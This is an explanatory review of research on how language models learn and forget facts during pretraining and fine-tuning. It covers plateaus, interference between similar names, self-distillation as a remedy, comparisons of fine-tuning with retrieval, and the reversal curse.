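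The copy that scored zero had also learned the capitals. When Jang and colleagues took the hidden state it produced just before answering "The capital of X is" and inserted it at the same point in the list-style request, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. This qualifies the earlier advice about rewording, since a model can use a fact it has seen in only one form in other forms if it has already practiced those forms on different facts. But the practice didn't carry over to every wording, and the copy that had practiced five forms completed "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5 percent of the time.

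### A plateau before the first fact

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly examined models after pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues tracked learning during training, using a model with 44 million parameters and biographies of, by default, 64,000 people. The biographies were varied from the start. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, the sentences appeared in random order, and every sentence repeated the person's name. For each person, they held out five templates per attribute for testing.

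They scored the model by its loss on the attribute, which is

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct value)

Suppose there are 100 equally common majors. A model that has learned nothing about a particular person should give each major a probability of 1/100, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. An average loss below 4.6 means that the model has stored information about individuals. The loss can also reveal overconfidence. If the model puts 90 percent on the wrong major and spreads the rest evenly, its loss is about 6.9, higher than if it had given every major the same probability.

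Learning went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned which values were common for each attribute, which brought its loss to the no-knowledge level. Then the loss stayed flat, sometimes for a large part of training. Finally, it fell again as the model began to learn facts about individuals. The same phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in one that replaced attention with another mechanism. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes similar stages with another kind of synthetic data.

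The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, across populations from 4,000 to 256,000. This is probably because the model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person, and each person comes up less often in a larger population.

The model is still changing while the loss is flat. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier studies of trained models had traced how these layers work together to recall a fact about a person. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the person's name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then act like a lookup table, with the name as the key, and add stored information about the person. When the text reaches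 a phrase such as "holds a degree in", a later attention layer selects the relevant information, which the model uses to predict the next word.

Zucchet and colleagues proposed that the plateau lasts until the attention part of this circuit forms. Training corrects errors by tracing them back through the model. If attention doesn't yet connect the missing major to the person's name, the correction goes mostly to irrelevant words, and the lookup table hardly learns.

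To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the reference model's plateau. Patterns saved during the plateau helped more the later they were saved. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because the reference model was then attending to the words that indicate the type of attribute and too little to the names.

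The experiment is good evidence that the formation of attention patterns causes the plateau. The evidence that these patterns make up the circuit described above is weaker, because it comes from observing that attention to names rises during the plateau.

If the circuit works for everyone once it exists, building it on a few people first should help. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may partly explain the celebrity effect. In one run with 128,000 people, they trained the model on a smaller group before moving to the full population, and it reached 94.9 percent accuracy. Training for the same number of steps on only 83,000 people would have given about 63 percent accuracy on the full population, because the training data would have left out the rest.

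### Fine-tuning on new people

Zucchet and colleagues then took a model trained on biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within about a hundred steps, performance on the original people dropped sharply, while the model learned very little about the new people until it had trained for longer. The drop was larger when there were more new people. At the worst point, the loss on the original people was close to that of a model with no knowledge of them, but the model still answered some questions about them correctly.

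The novelty of the people seems to matter more than the extra training. In a separate experiment, the researchers pretrained a model on a population in which 8,000 people appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000. Its accuracy on facts about the rarer group was about 50 percent. Fine-tuning on that group raised it to almost 70 percent and caused no comparable collapse.

These models become overconfident as they learn their first facts, which makes facts about new people harder to learn. Soon after the plateau ended, the model's loss on 16,000 people it had never read about rose above the no-knowledge level. Fine-tuning on new people therefore starts from confident mistakes, and the model loses old facts during the many steps it needs to correct them. The model was somewhat less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so its confidence could help detect invented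 answers.

Replay, which here means mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, helped the model recover after the initial drop and reduced the final loss, but it didn't prevent the drop.

Zucchet and colleagues place the damage mainly in the feed-forward layers. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests the model was still attending to the right tokens. They also built a tiny network with a single feed-forward layer of 256 units and no attention, and trained it to match 8,192 random keys with 30 possible values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it lost the old ones much as the full model had. Feed-forward memories alone can therefore produce this kind of forgetting, though the experiment can't show that they are its only source in the full model.

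### Facts that are hidden rather than erased

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the weights have lost the facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

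At various points in training, the researchers copied the model, briefly retrained the copy on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining can't teach the answers to the test questions, because each attribute of each person is a separate fact. A copy taken after those 150 steps still scored nearly 100 percent once retrained, and one taken at the end of training scored 96 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but had mostly lost the ability to apply it to the questions.

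In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), including Zucchet, studied a case in which a model partly recovered forgotten facts without retraining on old material. They split the possible values of each attribute into two halves and pretrained a small model on two groups of 2,000 people. Group A's values came from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose values all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined.

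At the start of fine-tuning, the model's errors on the new people have one thing in common, which is that too much probability goes to group A's half of the values. Each correction pushes probability the other way. Because the sentences about a given attribute look alike for everyone, the push also affects predictions about the original people. For each fact about group A, Palit and colleagues divided the change in the model's scores for the possible answers into two parts:

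change in scores = average change across group A + remainder specific to the fact

Subtracting the average eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. The model still held the facts, but a shift common to all of them had obscured them. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift also begins to interfere with predicting their attributes, so further training partly reverses it. The changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

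This suggests that "corruption" is too strong a word for some of the early damage Zucchet and colleagues saw, but it doesn't fully explain that damage. They gave their new people attributes from the same lists as the original people. When Palit and colleagues did the same, they saw a slow, steady decline instead of a collapse and recovery.

The newer study also makes it less certain where the damage occurs. Its main model had no feed-forward layers, and the shift came mostly from the weights that determine what information attention passes on. The stable attention patterns in the 2025 study show only where attention goes, so they don't rule out such a change.

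### Small models and unconnected facts

The main model in the 2025 study is about one-ninetieth the size of Qwen 3 4B, itself a small model, and most of the study's results come from a single run of each configuration. Model size is probably not the most serious limitation for the storage results, since Allen-Zhu and Li report the same failures with a billion-parameter model and biographies of 20 million people.

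The training text is a bigger concern. When the people change, a model trained only on templated biographies has all of its training data replaced, whereas a company's manuals share most of their vocabulary and grammar with ordinary pretraining data. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this is why they found more forgetting than Chang and colleagues, who inserted passages into a real pretraining run. The speed of the collapse is therefore a poor guide to what a full-size model would lose. *What the Loss Curve Misses* uses a more natural test, with biographies of 20,000 people scattered through ordinary web text, though its models are also small.

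Invented facts are easy to count because they are independent of one another, but most real facts are not. A doctor who reads about a new drug can often predict some of its side effects from its chemical class, whereas no one could predict from Anya Briar Forger's name that she studied communications. Whether facts are related in this way can affect forgetting as well as learning. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Olmo 2 1B on invented people, its recall of older facts fell and then recovered. When they used real products, whose names often hint at the manufacturer, its recall never recovered.

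## Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan and colleagues investigated whether fine-tuning on new facts always damages old ones or whether the damage comes from the way developers usually train. They repeated the 2024 experiment of Gekhman and colleagues on newer open models, then tested three explanations of the damage against each other. Their results favor the explanation that similar facts interfere with each other. They also found a way to prevent most of the loss while the model still learned the new material.

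### Format first, then facts

The main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, trained on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. The facts covered four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a creative work's language and its country of origin. The test used HighlyKnown facts left out of training. It measures factual forgetting more directly than the 2024 test, which also included questions the model had never been able to answer.

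In the first epoch or two, the model learned the format of the task, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached about 93 percent. It then gradually learned the unknown facts. By the end it answered 94.6 percent of them correctly, but its accuracy on the held-out facts had fallen to 78 percent. A copy trained on the known facts alone finished at 95.8 percent, so training for longer did no harm by itself.

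The same thing happened with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, though their accuracy fell a little less. Their held-out accuracy ended at about 85 percent, compared with 95 to 97 percent without the Unknown facts. Both models lost more accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, which they had recalled less reliably. Llama fell from about 63 to 45 percent on these facts, and Qwen from about 68 to 49 percent.

Leaving out the Unknown facts also did harm. The small model originally answered about 16 percent of WeaklyKnown questions correctly. That fell to below 5 percent after training only on HighlyKnown facts, but only to about 14 percent after training on the full mixture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it barely knows. Filtering out unfamiliar facts therefore protects what the model knows well, but possibly not what it knows least well.

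### Guessing, lack of room, or interference

One explanation is Schulman's conjecture that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to guess. If the model then guesses even on questions it could previously answer, the damage should depend on how many unfamiliar answers it was trained on, and the names of the new people or places shouldn't matter.

Another possibility is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts, so new facts displace old ones. In that case, the model should forget more old facts as it learns more new ones, again regardless of the names they contain.

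The third explanation is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so a change to what it stores about one town also changes what it recalls about similar towns. If this is right, the model should forget many more old facts when the new names resemble the old ones.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Becker and colleagues found good evidence of learned guessing when they compared how often models refused to write about obscure people. But that evidence is about questions the model couldn't have answered well in the first place, so it doesn't explain why a model that used to place Milan in Italy now places it in Greece.

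### Invented towns and random codes

Kaplan and colleagues tested the explanations against each other by changing only the names in the new facts. Each training question about a new fact asked which country an invented place was in, and the answer was a real country chosen at random. In one version, they made the names by combining pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the places had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million.

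The model learned all the new facts in every run. Its accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with a million random identifiers.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for these names and its hidden states for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

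| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

In runs with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries in the answers with invented ones or with codes, which made hardly any difference. With each kind of answer, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like labels and about 4 when they had identifiers.

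This is strong evidence that the model had not run out of room. If there are about 200 countries to choose from, a million of these facts contain about 7.6 million bits of information, or about one bit for every 200 of the model's weights. The model stored them all and kept nearly everything else.

The evidence against guessing as the cause is weaker. If the model had learned to guess on every question, it would have done as badly after training on a million identifiers as after training on a million invented towns, but it did better after the identifiers. It might still have learned to guess only about places with names like the ones in training. The test wouldn't reveal that habit after training on identifiers, because no test question contains a string like Loc_fcfb46ee.

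Changes in the model's hidden states give some further support to interference. While the model learned the format, the hidden states for held-out places shifted by about 5 percent, measured as one minus cosine similarity. The shift stopped there when the new places had random identifiers, but grew to about 11 percent when they had name-like identifiers, which were more similar to the old places.

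### How overlapping keys cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model as an associative memory, which looks up each answer by means of a key. The key, k, is the vector that the model computes for a name. Each possible answer has a vector too, u. The memory is a matrix, W, formed by adding up one term for every stored fact:

W = sum of (u of the answer) × (k of the subject)ᵀ

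To answer a question about subject x, the model gives each candidate y the score

score of y = u of y · (W × k of x)

and picks the highest. If the keys were all at right angles, each question would bring back only its own fact. Keys for similar names overlap, so each question also brings back a little of the neighboring facts.

Suppose the memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and the only candidate answers are Italy and Greece. All the vectors have length 1, and the two answer vectors are at right angles. A question about Milan gives Italy a score of 1 and Greece a score of 0. Bergadena's key overlaps Milan's by 0.8, so before any training, a question about Bergadena gives Italy a score of 0.8.

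Each step of training the model to answer "Greece" for Bergadena raises the score for Greece and lowers the score for Italy by the same amount. For Greece to lead by 1, both scores must move by 0.9, which takes Greece to 0.9 and Italy to −0.1. This also moves Milan's scores by 0.8 times as much, or 0.72. If the new place is instead a random identifier whose key overlaps Milan's by only 0.1, its scores need to move by 0.55, and Milan's move by 0.055.

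| Scores for a question about Milan | Italy | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| After learning that Bergadena is in Greece | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| After learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.945 | 0.055 |

The model now gets Milan wrong in the first case and right in the second. In a real model, one new fact would rarely do this much harm, because keys have many more dimensions and training steps are small. But thousands of small pushes add up. If ρ is the overlap between an old key and a new one, Kaplan and colleagues find that forgetting should increase with

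S = sum of ρ² over all the new facts

It should also increase with the learning rate and decrease with the right answer's initial lead. The second prediction fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, where that lead was presumably smaller.

The account predicts which facts are damaged more, but not by how much. If ρ were the similarity to real cities in the earlier table, a million random identifiers would give an S of at least 200,000, and 10,000 invented names would give at most 10,000. Yet the identifiers did less damage, so much of that measured similarity can't be the kind that causes interference. The derivation also assumes that no new fact shares an answer with another new fact or with an old one. Both assumptions are false here because countries repeat. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and use the theory only to predict an order.

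### Keeping new facts out

Many developers fine-tune a model to change its format or tone and don't want it to learn any facts. For them, Kaplan and colleagues suggest training only the attention layers and freezing the rest.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
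| All, with no Unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

With only its attention layers in training, the model still learned the format and answered 94.6 percent of the known training questions. But it learned almost none of the new facts and forgot almost none of the old ones. Training part of each feed-forward layer gave a result in between, with 24.2 percent of the new facts learned and 88.3 percent accuracy on the old ones. The loss seems to depend on how much the model learns rather than on which weights change. (The paper isn't consistent about this remedy. A passage on the larger models describes training the whole attention block as insufficient, although the results for the small model show that it works.)

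### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Freezing is no help to someone who wants the model to learn the facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a copy of the student itself, saved after the first epoch, when it knows the format but few of the new facts. The student goes on training with

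loss = task loss + λ × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The task loss is the ordinary one, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives Italy 90 percent and Greece 10 percent, and the student has drifted to 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.37. If the student hasn't moved, it is zero. The number λ sets how much the divergence counts, and τ, the temperature, makes both sets of probabilities sharper or flatter before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, which sharpens them.

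The penalty also applies to the new facts, which the teacher doesn't know, but the student can still learn them. For a one-token answer with λ and τ both equal to 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and complete certainty in the correct answer. If the teacher gave Greece 2 percent for Bergadena, the student ends at 51 percent, enough to make Greece its top answer. With τ = 0.5, the correct answer also ends with at least half the probability. The student may assign new facts lower probability than it would after ordinary SFT, but a score that counts only right answers wouldn't show this.

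With self-distillation, the small model learned 93.4 percent of the Unknown facts, almost as many as with ordinary SFT, and finished with 90.8 percent accuracy on the held-out facts. Its accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points with ordinary SFT. The two larger models ended at about 95 percent, which means the method prevented roughly 80 percent of their forgetting.

Using a copy of the model saved before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst accuracy on old ones, perhaps because that copy hadn't yet learned the format. Copies saved after later epochs had already begun to forget. A larger λ protected more of the old facts but slowed the learning of new ones.

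Kaplan and colleagues also compared self-distillation with methods that limit changes to the weights. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. A distance penalty pulls the weights toward their values in a saved copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation is similar, but pulls harder on the weights it estimates are important for old knowledge. The researchers also tried a LoRA adapter, which people often recommend to limit forgetting. The table gives each method's result at its best setting.

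| Method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Distance penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA adapter | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

None of the weight-based methods recovered more than about 5 points. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation reached 86.9 percent on old facts, but the model then learned only 44.4 percent of the new ones. The associative-memory account suggests that these methods fall short because a limit on the size of a change treats all changes alike, whether they leave the model's answer about Milan intact or make it place Milan in Greece. Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in the answers themselves. Consistent with this explanation, Kaplan and colleagues found that self-distillation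 worked just as well when they compared only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but did no better than ordinary SFT when they used 76 random tokens.

### When a whole type of fact is new

Kaplan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the damage can be much worse when one type of fact is entirely unfamiliar. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university, and used continued pretraining to teach the details of 2,000 of them to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half.

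In some runs, all the training questions of one type were replaced with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen. When the replaced questions were about birth years, three epochs of training cut accuracy on the test people's birth years from 54.9 to 25.2 percent. Accuracy on the other three types, for which the training questions were still about known people, fell by less than 4 percentage points. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata, which were less similar to the training questions, fell from 19.9 to 17.9 percent. It fell further, to 14.3 percent, when the replaced questions were about universities.

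Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unfamiliar people within one type of question. When the other questions of that type were about known people, accuracy fell slowly until unfamiliar people made up most of the questions, then sharply. When the researchers removed the questions about known people, training on even a few unfamiliar people did severe damage. They conclude that the share of new facts within one type of knowledge matters more than the share in the whole training set. This seems plausible, but removing those questions also leaves the model with very little practice at that type of question, which may account for some of the difference.

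This is discouraging for a company that wants to add its product codes, because every example of that type would be new. Larger models also had this problem. After one epoch of training in which every example of a type was new, accuracy on old facts of that type fell by about 81 percent of its original value in Qwen 3 8B and 74 percent in Qwen 2.5 32B.

Dang and colleagues also measured how much the model attended to the person's name just before it stated a fact, averaging over the middle and later layers. As the share of unfamiliar people rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values made the model forget much less, even though it trained until it answered more than 95 percent of the training questions correctly. This suggests that the change in attention causes some of the damage.

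If the model relies less on the name, it must rely more on the rest of the question. Consistent with this, the damage spread to questions with similar wording. In one set of tests, the model trained on tasks that required a short calculation or comparison, such as deciding whether someone's birth year was odd. When the facts in one task were unfamiliar, accuracy on that task fell by 25.6 percent. Accuracy fell by 16.6 percent on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by only 6.7 percent on questions with the same meaning in different words.

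Weaker attention is hard to reconcile with some of the other results. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues saw the full amount of forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward layers, so forgetting doesn't require any change to the attention weights. Changes in the feed-forward layers could still alter attention indirectly, because each attention layer works on the output of the layers before it. Interference between similar names and reliance on familiar wording may also be two separate ways of losing the same fact.

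Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which saves some examples about known people for the end of training. When these made up 20 percent of the data and the rest was unfamiliar, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Shuffling the same examples through the training data helped less. KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that the final examples didn't cover, so it does more than restore particular answers. But these scores cover only old facts and don't measure how many new facts the model retained after the last stage.

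### Instructions and recent news

To test data more typical of fine-tuning than lists of towns, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers, many of which contain facts only in passing. They then tested the model on 229 facts it had known well. Its final accuracy was 79.5 percent with ordinary SFT, 85.2 percent with self-distillation and 86.0 percent with attention-only training. The highest accuracy in any run was 86.9 percent.

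These results agree with the earlier ones, but the effect is small. The untrained model scored 82.1 percent, so ordinary SFT lowered the overall score by less than 3 points. The gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation was 13 questions. A stronger model also judged instruction following by comparing each version's answers with reference answers. It chose the version's answers 50.5 percent of the time after ordinary SFT, 52.3 percent after self-distillation and 47.2 percent after attention-only training. Repeated tests of the same model varied by a point or two, so self-distillation did not clearly harm instruction following, while attention-only training may have harmed it slightly.

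Self-distillation has done less well on recent news, which is a harder test. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions about events after their pretraining ended. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on held-out questions from about 1 percent to between 35 and 48 percent. In an existing form of self-distillation, the student writes its own answers and a teacher that can see the correct answer supplies the target probabilities. This preserved old abilities well but raised accuracy to only 6 to 10 percent. A student that knows nothing about an event writes wrong answers, and the teacher's corrections to them aren't very informative.

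Zhu and colleagues had the teacher supply its probabilities along the correct answer instead. The models learned about as much news as with ordinary SFT, but they also lost about as much general ability, with their average score on five general benchmarks falling by 4 to 8 points. Most of the loss was on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the smallest model's score dropped from 58.6 to 36.5 percent.

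Kaplan and colleagues used neither of these methods. Zhu and colleagues tried something closer to theirs, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and found that the model learned substantially less news once λ reached 0.3. This is probably because the penalty used a teacher with no fine-tuning, which Kaplan and colleagues also found slows learning. Zhu and colleagues reported only new learning for this penalty, so nobody yet knows whether a better-timed teacher would protect old facts while a model learns the news.

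### Whether forgetting is inevitable

Self-distillation shows that learning new facts doesn't have to cause much forgetting. With it, the same model trained on the same data can learn nearly as many new facts and lose 2 points instead of 15. A developer who sees old knowledge disappear during fine-tuning should therefore suspect the training method before concluding that the model can't hold both old and new facts. Nobody should rely on forgetting to stop a model from learning new facts, either.

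It is less certain how far this extends. Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues studied the damage and their own remedy on models of up to 32 billion. Both sizes are far below those of today's leading models. Neither group tested models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and Dang and colleagues' reasoning tasks had short, fixed solutions. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts a model can't recall directly, so some facts these experiments count as forgotten might come back if the model could reason first.

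The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has tested facts learned through self-distillation with reworded questions. The figures of 93 and 95 percent come from asking the model the same questions it trained on. The method has solved the problem of keeping old knowledge, but it has not been shown to add new knowledge that a model can use.

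## Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the problems of losing old facts and failing to learn new ones in a usable form. In most experiments that compare the two methods, retrieval performs much better than fine-tuning. The margin depends on the kind of training the researchers chose and on whether the search found the right passage.

### News from after the training cutoff

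Ovadia and colleagues made the first widely cited comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after their models' training data ended, and split them into short passages. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each passage and picked the two most specific. After checking these by hand, the researchers had 910 questions with four options each. They counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer.

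They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their "fine-tuning" was a short run of continued pretraining. It made at most five passes through the Wikipedia text, which contained no questions, so the results don't show how well SFT would have worked. In a second version, the models also trained on ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Version of the model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
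|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuned on passages and paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages, with retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuned on passages and paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised Mistral's accuracy by 39 points. Training on the passages raised it by 2 points, and adding the paraphrases brought the gain to 11. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in all three models, which fits the biography experiments.

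If a passage in the prompt states who won an election, the model only has to find the name and match it to one of the answer options. A fine-tuned model must already have stored the name in its weights and linked it to the words the question happens to use.

Training on the passages made Llama 2 score below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. It also made the model worse at using a passage in the prompt, with accuracy under retrieval falling from 58.5 to 32.6 percent. The other two models lost only about 6 points with retrieval, so Llama 2's large drop is probably not typical. But all three used retrieved text less well after fine-tuning, even when the training included the paraphrases.

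The researchers also tested five subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions: anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory. Much of this material was probably in the models' pretraining data, and the differences were far smaller. On average, retrieval raised accuracy by 6 points and fine-tuning by 1.5. In 2 of the 30 comparisons, fine-tuning did slightly better than retrieval.

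Novelty probably explains part of the larger gap on news, but the test's design also helped retrieval. GPT-4 wrote every news question from a passage in the collection, so the collection always contained the answer. A set of Wikipedia articles may not answer a given chemistry question.

### Obscure subjects and small archives

Facts about obscure people and places are a harder test of fine-tuning, because they seldom appear in the text a model was trained on. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on questions about such facts, using twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. A typical question is "In what city was Lisa Miller born?"

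The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One language model turned the opening section of each relevant Wikipedia page into question-answer pairs, and the other models trained on these pairs, mostly through a LoRA adapter. For retrieval, the researchers first assumed an ideal search that always supplied the opening section of the right page.

On PopQA, a dataset of 14,000 questions, Mistral 7B answered 21.5 percent correctly with no help, 30.7 percent after fine-tuning and 80.3 percent with ideal retrieval. The generated training questions may have missed some of the tested facts, which would put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points.

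The researchers then replaced the ideal search with real ones. The best of these put the right page first for about 59 percent of the questions, and Mistral answered 60.1 percent correctly when given that search's top result. This was 20 percentage points lower than with the ideal search, but still almost twice as high as with fine-tuning. If Mistral uses the right page equally well with either search, it must have correctly answered about 31 percent of the questions for which the real search put another page first, either from memory or because that page also contained the answer.

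Retrieval helped most with the subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, which are also the ones models know least about. The search worked better for these subjects too, probably because fewer other pages mention them.

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval gave mixed results. With the right page in the prompt, StableLM2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 76.1 percent before fine-tuning and 82.1 percent after fine-tuning with an adapter. When the researchers instead updated all its weights on the same data, it scored only 32.5 percent. Full fine-tuning had taught it more facts than the adapter did, but left it much worse at answering from the page. Mistral lost about 2 points even with an adapter.

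Many organizations have only a small collection of documents. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions about each. The model wrote its own answers, and another language model graded them against reference answers.

Retrieving the single best-matching article worked almost as well as giving the model the correct article every time. Continued pretraining on the unchanged articles helped only modestly. Training on many rewrites of each article in four styles did much better and came within a few points of whole-article retrieval.

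This last result may be somewhat too favorable to training. One of the four styles was questions and answers, and in the main comparison GPT-4o wrote both these and the test questions, so some training questions may have been very similar to test questions. Without that style, training on rewrites only approached the performance of a weaker form of retrieval that supplied pieces of articles instead of whole ones. Still, the result suggests that retrieval outperforms training on raw text partly because there is too little raw text, and training on larger synthetic datasets has since closed most of the gap.

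### When supervised fine-tuning scores higher

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking. The researchers split Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024 into 200-token passages. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two or more facts, about each passage. This produced more than 10,000 questions with four options each.

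Mistral 7B scored 27.6 percent without further training or retrieval, 32.0 percent after continued pretraining, 65.4 percent with retrieval and 81.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same for the two other models. The weak result for continued pretraining matches the findings of Ovadia and colleagues, but supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 16 points.

The fine-tuned model was trained on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested on questions written by GPT-4. Both sets of questions were about the same passages, so the model had already trained on questions about the events in the test, and presumably often about the same facts. This is a legitimate way to teach a model the contents of documents, since a developer could do the same with its own. But it doesn't show that a model would do as well on questions nobody had anticipated.

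The fine-tuned model also had more practice at the task. It trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions and had an extra output layer for choosing among the options, while the retrieval version had three worked examples in its prompt. On QASC, an established set of science questions with eight options, supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy in physics from 35.4 to 80.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for retrieval. Pretraining probably covered much of that physics, so much of the gain may come from learning how to handle the questions.

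Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT can mix learning facts with learning the patterns of a task. They could have separated the two by fine-tuning a model on questions about other events, or by giving the retrieval model the same practice, but they report neither test. Their result is good evidence that SFT can produce high scores on questions similar to its training data, but weaker evidence that the model learned the news better through SFT than it could have by reading retrieved text.

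### The reversal curse

A language model fine-tuned on the fact that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time* often can't say who directed *A Journey Through Time*, though a person who had read the same fact could. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 models on facts about invented celebrities and gave this failure its name.

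The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The training data also included a third group of people, described in both orders in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
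|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). The first row somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the answers to its reversed questions are descriptions and had to match exactly. In the second row, the answers to the reversed questions are just names, and the model still got none right. It gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data.

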